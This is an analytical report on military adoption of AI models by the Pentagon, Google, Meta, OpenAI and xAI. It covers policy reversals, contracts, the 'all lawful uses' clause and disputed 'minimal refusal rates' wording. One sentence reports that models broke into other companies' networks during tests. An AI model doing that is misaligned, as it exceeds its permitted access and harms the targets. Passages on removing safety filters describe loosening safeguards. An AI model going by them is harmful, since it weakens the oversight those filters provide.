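Meta was not among the eight companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 announcement on classified networks. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* identified Nvidia and Reflection as the suppliers of open models. Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, does not list Llama among the models on the portal, GenAI.mil.

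Llama can still reach classified networks without a Pentagon agreement for Meta. Scale claimed that Defense Llama was on some of them in 2024. Executive Gov (2025) reported that the Army planned to extend its workspace to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for Secret information, and to higher networks by the end of May 2025. Ask Sage said its platform was authorized at IL5, IL6 and Top Secret (KMWorld, *Ask Sage partners with DoD and U.S. Army*). AWS, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the eight companies on the Pentagon's list, were also among Meta's original partners and could host Llama for military customers. These routes are plausible, but Scale's statement is the only evidence here that anyone has used Llama on a classified network.

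Meta also has a financial stake in Scale's military business, since it bought 49% of Scale in 2025 (Gokmen, *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI*, 2026). The $500 million contract, for analyzing data and supporting decisions, is five times the size of the $100 million deal Scale won in September 2025. Tadross told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the earlier contract (*Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal*, 2026), which suggests real demand for Scale's services. But Gokmen does not mention Llama, and Scale may do much of the work with other models.

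Meta has shifted its effort from Llama to a new model family called Muse. Military users can keep running their copies of Llama, but those copies will fall behind newer models. Muse is harder to use on a closed network when Meta withholds the weights, as it did when it launched Muse Spark 1.2 in August 2026. Five days later, Meta promised to publish the weights, according to *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026).

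On the same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a smaller open-weight model for laptops and other local machines. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists document analysis among the model's intended uses, and such a model would suit a unit that can't send its data outside its own systems. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that doesn't restrict what people use the software for. Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, called this "markedly different from Llama" in Saini (2026), *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*.

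The new license permits more than the November 2024 exception did. Neither American contractors nor PLA researchers need Meta's approval to use Glimmer for military work, and Meta could no longer call such use by the PLA a breach of its license. Meta's case for open models had hardly changed. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Meta's chief executive published an essay alongside the release, complaining that US restrictions benefit foreign labs.

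Meta's most visible defense work is now in hardware. In May 2025 it joined Anduril, a maker of military technology, to develop headsets that overlay information on a soldier's view, under a contract that Anduril had taken over from Microsoft (Bort 2025, *Meta and Anduril work on mixed reality devices for the US military*). Anduril is competing with Rivet for the Army program that will replace that contract, according to Road to VR's *Anduril Shows a Glimpse of EagleEye’s Wide Field-of-view Night Vision Imaging*. Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2* reported that Anduril had built hundreds of first-phase systems and had recently tested equipment with the Army's 75th Ranger Regiment. Anduril planned to supply hundreds of improved prototypes for tests starting in early 2027, and the Army might narrow the competition in 2028. A named combat unit has therefore tried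 equipment from a program in which Meta is a partner, but the equipment is still a prototype and the tests are not evidence that soldiers use Llama.

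## Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance, February 2025

Unlike OpenAI's and Meta's restrictions, which were rules for customers, Google's was a promise about its own conduct. The company made it in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract it was already carrying out.

### Project Maven and the 2018 pledge

Google signed that contract, for Project Maven, in September 2017. The Pentagon program used AI to analyze drone surveillance footage. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes the analysis as part of the military's targeting process. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to stop the work, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported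 that dozens resigned, though later accounts mention only several.

The protest persuaded Google not to renew the Maven contract. On 7 June 2018, days after Google confirmed this decision, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles and a list of four kinds of application that Google would not pursue. This pledge was meant to cover future contracts.

Pichai wrote that Google would continue to help armed forces with cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. In a separate post about its cloud business, Google acknowledged that it would have to give up some government contracts but promised to keep supplying productivity tools and other cloud services. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai did not explain how anyone would hold the company to its principles.

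### The old text and the new

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the four exclusions with three broad tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The table compares the old exclusions with the new wording in Google's *AI Principles* and in *Responsible AI*, the blog post that announced the update.

| Subject | 2018 text | February 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
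| Weapons | Excluded if their "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury | No specific rule |
| Surveillance | Excluded if it violated "internationally accepted norms" | No specific rule |
| International law and human rights | Excluded technologies whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles | Google will use "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with those principles |
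| Other harm | Where there was a material risk, Google would proceed only if the benefits substantially outweighed it | Google will assess whether benefits substantially outweigh risks in all its work |

The 2018 text allowed Google to weigh benefits against risks for harmful technology in general, but it ruled out building weapons whatever the benefit. Since February 2025, Google has applied that test to everything, including weapons, and Google itself judges whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

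Google had already promised "appropriate human direction and control" of its AI in its 2018 principles, so human oversight was not a new safeguard to replace the ban. In those principles, Google also considered whether it was supplying general-purpose tools or developing custom ones, a distinction it kept in the 2025 post. It had never promised that the exclusions were permanent, and had warned that the list "may evolve".

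Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI lab DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the company's reasons in the post. They described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead in AI. They called on companies and governments that share democratic values to create AI that "supports national security". They also argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology, and that bodies such as the G7 and the US standards agency NIST had produced common standards for it since 2018.

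These are reasons to work with the military, which the old principles already permitted. They don't explain why democracies need Google to be free to build surveillance tools that violate international norms. The standards are also a weak substitute for the pledge. NIST's framework, for example, is a voluntary method for managing risks and doesn't forbid any application.

Hassabis and Manyika did not mention that Google was removing the exclusions. When AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred the agency to Hassabis and Manyika's post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). AFP noted that the revision came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration, and after Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on AI safety. The timing suggests, but does not establish, that politics caused the change.

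Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International both condemned the reversal, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google staff had been objecting to military contracts long before the company dropped the pledge, because it had done a great deal of defense work while the pledge was in force.

### Defense work under the pledge

The pledge does seem to have led Google to give up one large opportunity. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. But Google also admitted that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it might not have won anyway.

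In December 2022, with the same principles in place, Google joined JEDI's successor, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. The Pentagon chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle for the program, which had a combined ceiling of $9 billion. The Pentagon awards this work in separate orders, so Google could avoid any that conflicted with its principles. In August 2023, Google joined DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which was well within the work that Pichai had said would continue.

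Project Nimbus was much harder to reconcile with the pledge. Israel awarded this $1.2 billion contract in 2021, and under it Google and Amazon supply the Israeli government with cloud infrastructure and AI. Google defended the contract in 2024 by saying that the work did not involve sensitive tasks, weapons or intelligence services, according to البوابة التقنية's *موظفو DeepMind يحتجون على عقود جوجل مع جهات عسكرية* (2024), an Arabic-language summary of a report in TIME. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes the contract as providing advanced AI tools to Israel's military and its top weapons manufacturers.

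Both accounts could be true, because a weapons manufacturer can use a cloud service for its payroll. But Google's assurance is reliable only to the extent that Google knows what its customers do. The 2018 wording made such contracts easier to defend, because injuring people is never the "principal purpose" of a general cloud service.

GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reported that about 200 DeepMind employees, some 5% of the lab, signed a letter on 16 May 2024 urging Google to drop its military contracts. They argued that any involvement with the military or weapons manufacturing conflicted with Google's stated principles. They asked Google to cut off military customers' access to DeepMind's technology and to create an internal body to prevent such use in future. Three months later, four employees told TIME that they had received no meaningful response.

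The signatories could also cite an older promise, from 2014, when Google acquired DeepMind and agreed to keep the lab's technology out of military and surveillance work. Yet TIME found that Google's contracts gave the US and Israeli militaries access to cloud services that included AI developed by DeepMind. This shows that Google was already offering DeepMind's technology to armed forces at least five months before it deleted the pledge, though not that they used it.

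The pledge, then, had mainly prevented custom work on weapons, and only by Google. Palantir and other contractors took over Maven, which the Pentagon went on to use for targeting.

### From the July 2025 contract to GenAI.mil

Google's first major agreement with the Pentagon after deleting the pledge came five months later, in July 2025. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that Google was one of four AI developers that won prototype agreements to develop AI workflows for national security missions. Anthropic also won one without abandoning its restrictions, so Google probably didn't need to delete its pledge to qualify.

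In December 2025, Gemini, Google's main AI model, became the first model on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. ChatGPT and Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, did not join until 31 August 2026, according to Vincent. Constantin (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* that the portal had grown from 80,000 users at launch to 1.5 million a day by June 2026. Most of what is publicly known about military use of Gemini concerns this portal.

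On 11 February 2026, Albergotti reported that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil. He also wrote that Google and xAI had earlier accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, and that both companies had "even removed some model-level restrictions". Google did not respond to his request for comment.

Albergotti was writing about GenAI.mil, an unclassified portal, while later reports that present Google's acceptance of similar terms as new in April 2026 concern classified networks. The later reports don't necessarily contradict him, because Google could have accepted the clause for GenAI.mil first and extended it to classified work later. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* says a company spokesperson called the April deal an extension of an agreement from November, though that doesn't reveal what the November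 terms were.

The claim about removed restrictions is harder to confirm. Albergotti did not specify which restrictions Google had lifted. Google reportedly promised in the April agreement to adjust its safety settings on request, which makes the claim plausible but isn't evidence that the company had already changed them.

### The classified agreement of April 2026

Google signed the classified agreement at 4 p.m. on Monday, 27 April 2026, according to a source quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Pentagon official confirmed the deal. Google told Bloomberg that it had amended an existing contract and that the Pentagon would get access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Reports differ on which contract Google amended. The spokesperson referred to November, but eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI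 Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) describes a change to the $200 million contract, apparently the one from July 2025.

Google has not published the agreement, so its terms are known only through leaks. The news site The Information first reported that the agreement allowed "any lawful government purpose", though The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* cautioned that this came from a single anonymous source. A source familiar with the deal soon confirmed in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) that it covered "all lawful use", and reporters obtained passages from the text.

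According to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, the agreement states that the models "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons, a category in which it includes choosing targets, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". However, it gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

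Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, argued that "should not" creates no enforceable obligation, unlike "shall not". If he is right, the Pentagon would not breach the contract by using Gemini in the ways this clause discourages. The phrase "appropriate human oversight", which Google had also used in its 2025 principles, adds little protection. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, said it does not necessarily require a person to step in between identifying a target and giving the order to fire.

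Google also reportedly agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Bullock took this to mean that Google must remove any technical safeguard that stops the Pentagon from doing something lawful. OpenAI, by contrast, says it kept full control over its safety mechanisms under its own classified agreement.

Google's agreement therefore looks more permissive than OpenAI's. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence told Nolan that it appeared "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Bullock thought that OpenAI, unlike Google, had given a contractual guarantee against some kinds of mass domestic surveillance. But he warned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

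The agreement shows that Google has permitted and contracted for classified use. Google was also one of the eight companies on the Pentagon's list of 1 May 2026. None of this shows which units use Gemini on classified networks, or for what. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, which summarizes a BBC investigation, notes that the reporting does not establish that Google's models independently select targets.

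### Staff protest in 2026

On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees sent Pichai an open letter asking him to refuse classified work. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed it openly. The signatories argued that Google could not know how the military used its models on classified networks, so refusing the work was "the only way to guarantee" that Google would not be associated with harm the models might cause. A DeepMind researcher anonymously told Nolan that the letter later reached about a thousand signatures.

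Staff had tried for months to prevent the deal. More than 900 had publicly supported Anthropic when it refused the Pentagon's terms, and over 100 had urged Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to reject any agreement that crossed red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly insisted Google would not give in. If Albergotti is right, Google had already accepted the same clause for the unclassified portal by then.

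Employees learned of the deal from news reports. The closest Google came to announcing it was a note in an internal newsletter, in which Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, supported an industry "consensus" on lawful use but did not mention an agreement.

In 2018 a petition and a few resignations stopped Google from renewing the Maven contract, but this time it kept the deal. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power. She said Google had also shut down its internal social network and many internal mailing lists after Maven, which made it harder for workers to organize. Google had also fired more than two dozen employees after protests against Nimbus in 2024.

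Deleting the pledge probably weakened the protesters' position too. In 2024, DeepMind's staff could accuse Google of violating its published principles. By 2026, those principles no longer contained a ban that the Pentagon agreement might breach, and Google could answer critics by saying it had reviewed its contracts for compliance with them.

Several people left instead. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, resigned in June, according to *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026). Alex Turner, who had researched AI safety at DeepMind, left the same month. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, left in October. He told the BBC that current models were "not robust enough" for military use and that Google seemed able to see little of how the Pentagon deployed them, according to Financial Express's *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals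 with US military*.

Sofia Liguori, who had worked at DeepMind on routing electricity through power grids, resigned later in October over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. She had joined a union drive at the lab and stayed another year to organize, helping to run a demonstration outside its London office in February 2026, according to *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* in HR NEWS. She concluded that petitions had not been enough and that staff should have gone on strike.

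These employees are credible witnesses to how Google handled the agreement internally, but they did not observe military use. Their main complaint was that people at Google could not find out what the Pentagon did with the models.

### Whether the deletion led to deployment

The table lists Google's military work and, in the last column, gives a judgment of whether the text of the 2018 pledge would have ruled out each step.

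| Date | Step | Time from the deletion | Would the 2018 text have ruled it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Google wins a share of Project Nimbus | Almost 4 years before | Disputed; Google held that it did not |
| December 2022 | Google joins the Pentagon's cloud contract | 26 months before | No, for general cloud services |
| July 2025 | Google wins a prototype agreement | 5 months after | Only for some tasks |
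| December 2025 | Gemini launches on GenAI.mil | 10 months after | Probably not |
| February 2026 | Google leaves a drone-swarm contest | 12 months after | Taking part, probably yes |
| 27 April 2026 | Google signs the classified agreement | Almost 15 months after | Probably, if it covers targeting |

Google had sold cloud services to the US and Israeli governments for years under the old principles before it deleted the pledge. It could also have supplied the unclassified Gemini chatbot to GenAI.mil with the pledge intact, at least if the Pentagon had accepted that limit on its use, because in 2018 Google had listed productivity tools among the things it would continue to supply to the military.

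The classified agreement is the deployment most likely to have been made possible by the deletion. Its wording discourages target selection only when human oversight is inadequate, which implies that Gemini may otherwise help select targets. Google might have argued that Gemini, like its cloud services, was not principally a weapon. But its cloud division had gone further in 2018 and promised not to support "the use of AI for weaponized systems", which would have been very difficult to reconcile with targeting.

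Even so, the deletion probably did not prompt the agreement. Google signed it almost 15 months later, after the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic and was looking for other suppliers. Tom's Hardware reported that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, called it a priority not to depend on a single vendor.

Google could still turn down weapons projects after it deleted the pledge. In February 2026, it withdrew from the drone-swarm contest in which OpenAI was taking part. Bloomberg reported that Google left after an internal ethics review. The public learned of the withdrawal only two months later, in the week that Google signed the classified agreement.

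## The Pentagon's contracts with AI developers, 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon's 2025 and 2026 agreements with AI developers are better evidence of military demand than the developers' policy changes, because a company can change its policies on its own but can sign a contract only if the Pentagon wants one. The agreements are still weak evidence that the military has used the developers' systems.

### The four prototype agreements

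OpenAI won the first agreement on 16 June 2025. On 14 July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced matching awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, and presented all four as one effort. According to CDAO (2025), the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of tasks with little supervision. The office's head, Doug Matty, expected these tools to support warfighting, intelligence and ordinary business systems.

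Under a prototype agreement, the Pentagon pays a company to build and demonstrate something but doesn't have to adopt the result. Kelly (2025), a vice president in Google's public sector business, wrote only that the Pentagon "may deploy" the company's AI. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* reported that the four developers would compete for individual orders, so a company could hold an agreement and win little further work.

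The CDAO already had other ways to give military users access to commercial models. In the same announcement, it listed the Army's Ask Sage workspace and models built into the Maven Smart System and Advana, the Pentagon's data analysis platform. The military was therefore already using these models when the July agreements added a direct relationship between the Pentagon and the developers, with no contractor or cloud company in between.

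### Money committed under the agreements

The Pentagon announces large contracts in daily notices. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's agreement, and its *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists the other three. Each agreement has a stated ceiling of $200 million, of which the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 (1.0%) at the time of award.

The July notice lists AIQ Phase LLC, which xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* identifies as the company that does business as xAI. The name xAI does not appear in the notice.

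| Company | Date of notice | Ceiling | Obligated at award | Share of ceiling | Latest total found | End date in award data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 June 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 1.0% | $1,999,999 (March 2026) | June 2027 |
| Anthropic | 14 July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 1.0% | $1,999,998 (August 2025) | July 2027 |
| Google | 14 July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 1.0% | $1,999,998 (August 2025) | July 2027 |
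| xAI | 14 July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | 1.0% | $1,999,998 (August 2025) | July 2027 |

Spending would reach the contract ceilings only if the Pentagon exercised all its options, as Breaking Defense noted when the awards came out. The official notices gave July 2026 as the estimated completion date, but Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years, which matches the later award data.

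HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal data on OpenAI's agreement, shows that by 31 March 2026 the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its value by one dollar. HigherGov also lists the agreement's maximum value as $1,999,999, so a reader who saw only that field would take it for a $2 million contract.

By then OpenAI had signed an expanded version of the agreement that covered classified networks. The Pentagon did not pay for that with one dollar. It may have paid through a cloud company or under a separate agreement, or it may not have committed the money yet. The data could also be incomplete.

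Less is known about the other three. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* (Anthropic), *HQ08832590013* (Google) and *HQ08832590015* (xAI) all show the original sum, but their data dates from 15 August 2025 and would not include anything the Pentagon committed after that.

Later spending is hard to trace because "other transaction" agreements are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending site. Poulson reports that another federal database was the main public source on more than $100 billion of military AI contracts until the Trump administration began to phase out anonymous access to it. The small sums in the public data are therefore a minimum.

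The Pentagon also committed the same amount to each developer, even though Claude was already on classified networks through Palantir in July 2025, while xAI announced its "Grok for Government" products on the day of the award. The amount looks like a standard opening payment, and it doesn't show how deeply the military used any of the models.

OpenAI's $3.5 million training contract with US Cyber Command is better evidence of intended use than its prototype agreement with the Pentagon, because it pays to train people at a named command. HigherGov dates the contract to 16 October 2025, four months after the prototype agreement, and shows that Cyber Command obligated the full sum for one year. According to public figures, that was 75% more than the Pentagon had committed to the prototype agreement.

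Large ceilings have become common in federal AI contracts. Brookings, a Washington research institute, found that the money committed to these contracts rose from $261 million to $675 million between its 2022 and 2024 reviews, while their potential value rose from $355 million to $4.6 billion. The committed share fell from about 74% to about 15%. For the four AI developers, the share was 1% at award, though their agreements had only just begun.

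### Collaboration in the released contracts

More of the agreements' content became public in September 2026, when The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The article drew on more than 400 pages that it obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The pages include the 2025 agreements and later amendments, many of them heavily redacted.

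The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four agreements also allow the Pentagon to share test datasets for military tasks, briefings on operational missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI with the developers. The developers can use this information to decide what to build and release.

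In return, the companies advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy. They brief it on how their models perform, current applications and what they expect future models to do. Google also agreed to brief officials, in classified and unclassified settings, on how adversaries use AI, and to lead seminars on responsible AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies are to take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis or operation.

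The contracts also require the companies to give the Pentagon forecasts of the risks their next models may pose. The reason given in the contracts is that developers can see the next wave of the technology coming and help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the dangers of their own products. She said their forecasts so far had offered little evidence and favored risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. She also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests.

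Developers know things about unreleased models that outsiders can't, so the Pentagon has a reason to ask for their forecasts. The Pentagon could also pay someone else to test the models before it uses them, rather than rely on the developers alone.

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, said the documents appear to be the first explicit account of how closely the labs and the Pentagon work together. In her view, the companies' engineers are helping to build systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The contract language that The Intercept quoted is broader, providing for repeated refinement of the models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". "Autonomous systems" could cover an armed drone, but also a supply vehicle or software that works unsupervised.

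Goodfriend also argued that such terms cast doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on military use. The terms don't strictly contradict those limits, since a developer could refuse to direct autonomous weapons and still work on unarmed systems. But the published passages don't restrict the work to unarmed systems.

These documents are strong evidence of planned collaboration. They show that the Pentagon wanted the developers' advice and expertise as well as their models, and that Anthropic agreed to much the same program as companies that had dropped their restrictions. They are much weaker evidence of use, because a briefing planned in a contract may never happen and a prototype may never reach a unit. The Intercept wrote that the prototypes became the basis of tools now deployed on classified networks, but the released pages include only one agreement for those networks,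 which is OpenAI's.

Later versions of the contracts contain extra deliverables, which suggests that the program grew. The government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. In OpenAI's case, the public spending data show an increase of one dollar, which is hard to reconcile with such growth and is another reason to distrust the data.

### The "all lawful uses" clause

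OpenAI said its first Pentagon contract required the Pentagon to comply with the company's usage policies, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*. Eight months later, OpenAI agreed that the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes.

Under the older arrangement, a use had to be legal and comply with the developer's policy. If the policy forbade choosing targets for air strikes, an officer who used the model to rank enemy depots for attack would break the policy even if each strike was lawful. The "all lawful uses" clause removes the second requirement. It also gives more power to whoever decides what is lawful, which in classified work will usually be the government's own lawyers.

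The government defends the clause mainly as a matter of authority. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston, quoted by TechRadar, said the military would obey the Constitution, "not any woke AI company's terms of service". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, argued this more fully in a brief backing the government in Anthropic's lawsuit over how the Pentagon responded when the company refused the clause. *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026) summarizes the brief's position that private companies should not be able to dictate the terms of war to the government.

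A common standard for permitted uses would also make it easier for military units to switch between models. The Pentagon has said it wants several AI suppliers so that it doesn't become locked in to one. If each supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, a task might be allowed with one model and barred with another.

The argument from authority is strongest if existing law already sets sensible limits on what AI makes possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes this, warning that the law "has not yet caught up" with AI (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also reported experts' concern that a model can combine scattered data about a person's movements, finances and searches into a detailed picture of their life, even if each piece is harmless and legal to hold. Analysts could already combine such data by hand, but not for millions of people at once.

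Senator Warren made the same objection in her July letter, writing that the Pentagon regularly buys commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data and that no law prohibits it from using lethal autonomous weapons (Warren, 2026). The Pentagon has a directive requiring that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But this is the Pentagon's own policy, and Warren asked whether it planned to change it.

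The claim that a company dictates the terms of war also overstates what a usage policy does. A developer that prohibits a certain use withholds only its own product, and the Pentagon can buy another. The claim is stronger once a unit already depends on the model, because a refusal could then disrupt an operation.

Khlaaf told The Intercept she was worried that private corporations were making decisions in warfare that belong to states, including decisions about the safeguards that limit a state's military use of AI. Her concern is close to the Pentagon's complaint, but she also fears models with few safeguards. If Congress wrote the limits into law, neither the companies nor the Pentagon would set them alone.

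The clause itself is only evidence of permission. The Pentagon's insistence on it is a little more informative, since the Pentagon was willing to lose Anthropic, its most deeply embedded supplier, over it. The Pentagon may have been planning uses that a developer would forbid, or it may have objected to any company having a veto. Public statements by its allies mostly support the second explanation, but both could be true.

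### The classified agreements with xAI and OpenAI

xAI agreed to classified work before OpenAI did. Warren's letter cites an Axios report of 23 February 2026 that the company and the Pentagon had reached a deal to use Grok in classified systems. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* places both xAI's and OpenAI's deals in March, which does not match that report or the date on OpenAI's contract. It also describes their language as similar to that of Google's later agreement.

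Little else is public about xAI's terms. The company did not answer The Intercept's questions about its contracts. Warren asked the Pentagon how the February agreement differed from the ones it announced in May.

On the afternoon of 27 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that a deal with the Pentagon was emerging, and he announced it a few hours later. Fortune (2026) reported that he told staff the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", meaning layers of technical controls around the model. Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed".

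The next day OpenAI published the three limits it says it secured, on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It claimed the agreement had more guardrails than any previous one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. Outsiders can't check this without both contracts, and the number of guardrails matters less than their wording. OpenAI also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

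The wording varied even among OpenAI's own statements. According to Bloomberg, Altman's announcement described a principle of "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems". This principle is weaker than a ban on using the models to direct autonomous weapons, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own targets.

Surveillance posed a similar difficulty. The Intercept interprets the agreement as ultimately allowing any use the government considers legal. If so, a promise not to carry out mass domestic surveillance would rule out only what meets the legal definition of surveillance, which may not cover the analysis of data the Pentagon has bought.

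Late on Monday 2 March, within days of the deal, OpenAI published new contract language meant to ensure that the Pentagon would not use its models for domestic surveillance. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) noted that, according to Axios's sources the next morning, the two sides had not yet formally signed the revision. The protection OpenAI had announced was therefore not yet binding.

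The speed of the revision suggests that the critics had found a weakness in the first version. In the same update, OpenAI said it would join a continuing forum on AI capabilities, privacy and national security. In September, its spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement contained all three restrictions. He did not provide the full contract, so it remains unclear how the final surveillance clause compares with the one OpenAI published in March.

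The Intercept obtained a redacted version of the amendment dated 27 February. Under it, OpenAI places its engineers with the military to help government staff install and use its models. The engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands and the commands that run a particular theater of operations.

The amendment allowing OpenAI to send engineers to a theater command is the clearest sign in the released documents that the Pentagon expected to use OpenAI's models close to military operations. A chatbot for office work would hardly need engineers there. But the amendment does not show that any have gone. If any did, OpenAI would know more about how the military uses its models than a company that only provides remote access.

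The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. It might set out OpenAI's right to monitor use, the Pentagon's duty to supervise the system, or both. None of the released documents on Google or xAI has such a section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, which might contain oversight terms. The amendment's 27 February text predates the March revision, so even an unredacted copy would not contain the new language on surveillance.

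### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The most disputed document is an updated version of OpenAI's prototype agreement, numbered P00003. In it, the Pentagon asks OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". Commercial models refuse some requests because their developers train them to. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize drone strike targets. The document does not specify which requests a Mission Model should accept.

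OpenAI denies ever agreeing to this. Evans said the document appeared to be an early Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

The Intercept had reasons to think the document was final. Its request had excluded drafts, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. On 6 February 2026, both sides signed a separate paper recording OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003. When The Intercept asked, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the final version.

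Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time. Days later, he or she said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no definite date. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant at the Pentagon, also suggested it might be a draft. He could not explain why the Pentagon had released it, promised a full account, and then stopped replying.

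The signed paper shows that OpenAI accepted a version of P00003, but it does not show which one. Bliss's denial covers only active contracts, so it would be true even if an earlier signed version had contained the phrase. OpenAI's denial covers every contract it has signed, and the company would take a serious risk by making it falsely while the government was preparing to release the correct document. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the lawsuit has no bearing on what the Pentagon's files contain.

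OpenAI's account is therefore plausible, but confirming it requires the final text. The 27 February version has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted everything beneath it.

Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the wording. Khlaaf took "minimal refusal" to mean a model with few or no safeguards, but military users may only have wanted a model that stopped refusing legitimate questions about weapons and warfare. Complaints about such refusals led Scale AI to build Defense Llama in 2024.

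On either reading, the Pentagon wanted help with tasks that commercial models tend to refuse. It would have had little reason to ask for this if it planned only to draft memos and summarize meetings. The request is therefore better evidence of the Pentagon's intentions than OpenAI's deletion of its military ban two years earlier, which reflected only what OpenAI wanted.

### The May 2026 agreements and Senator Warren's questions

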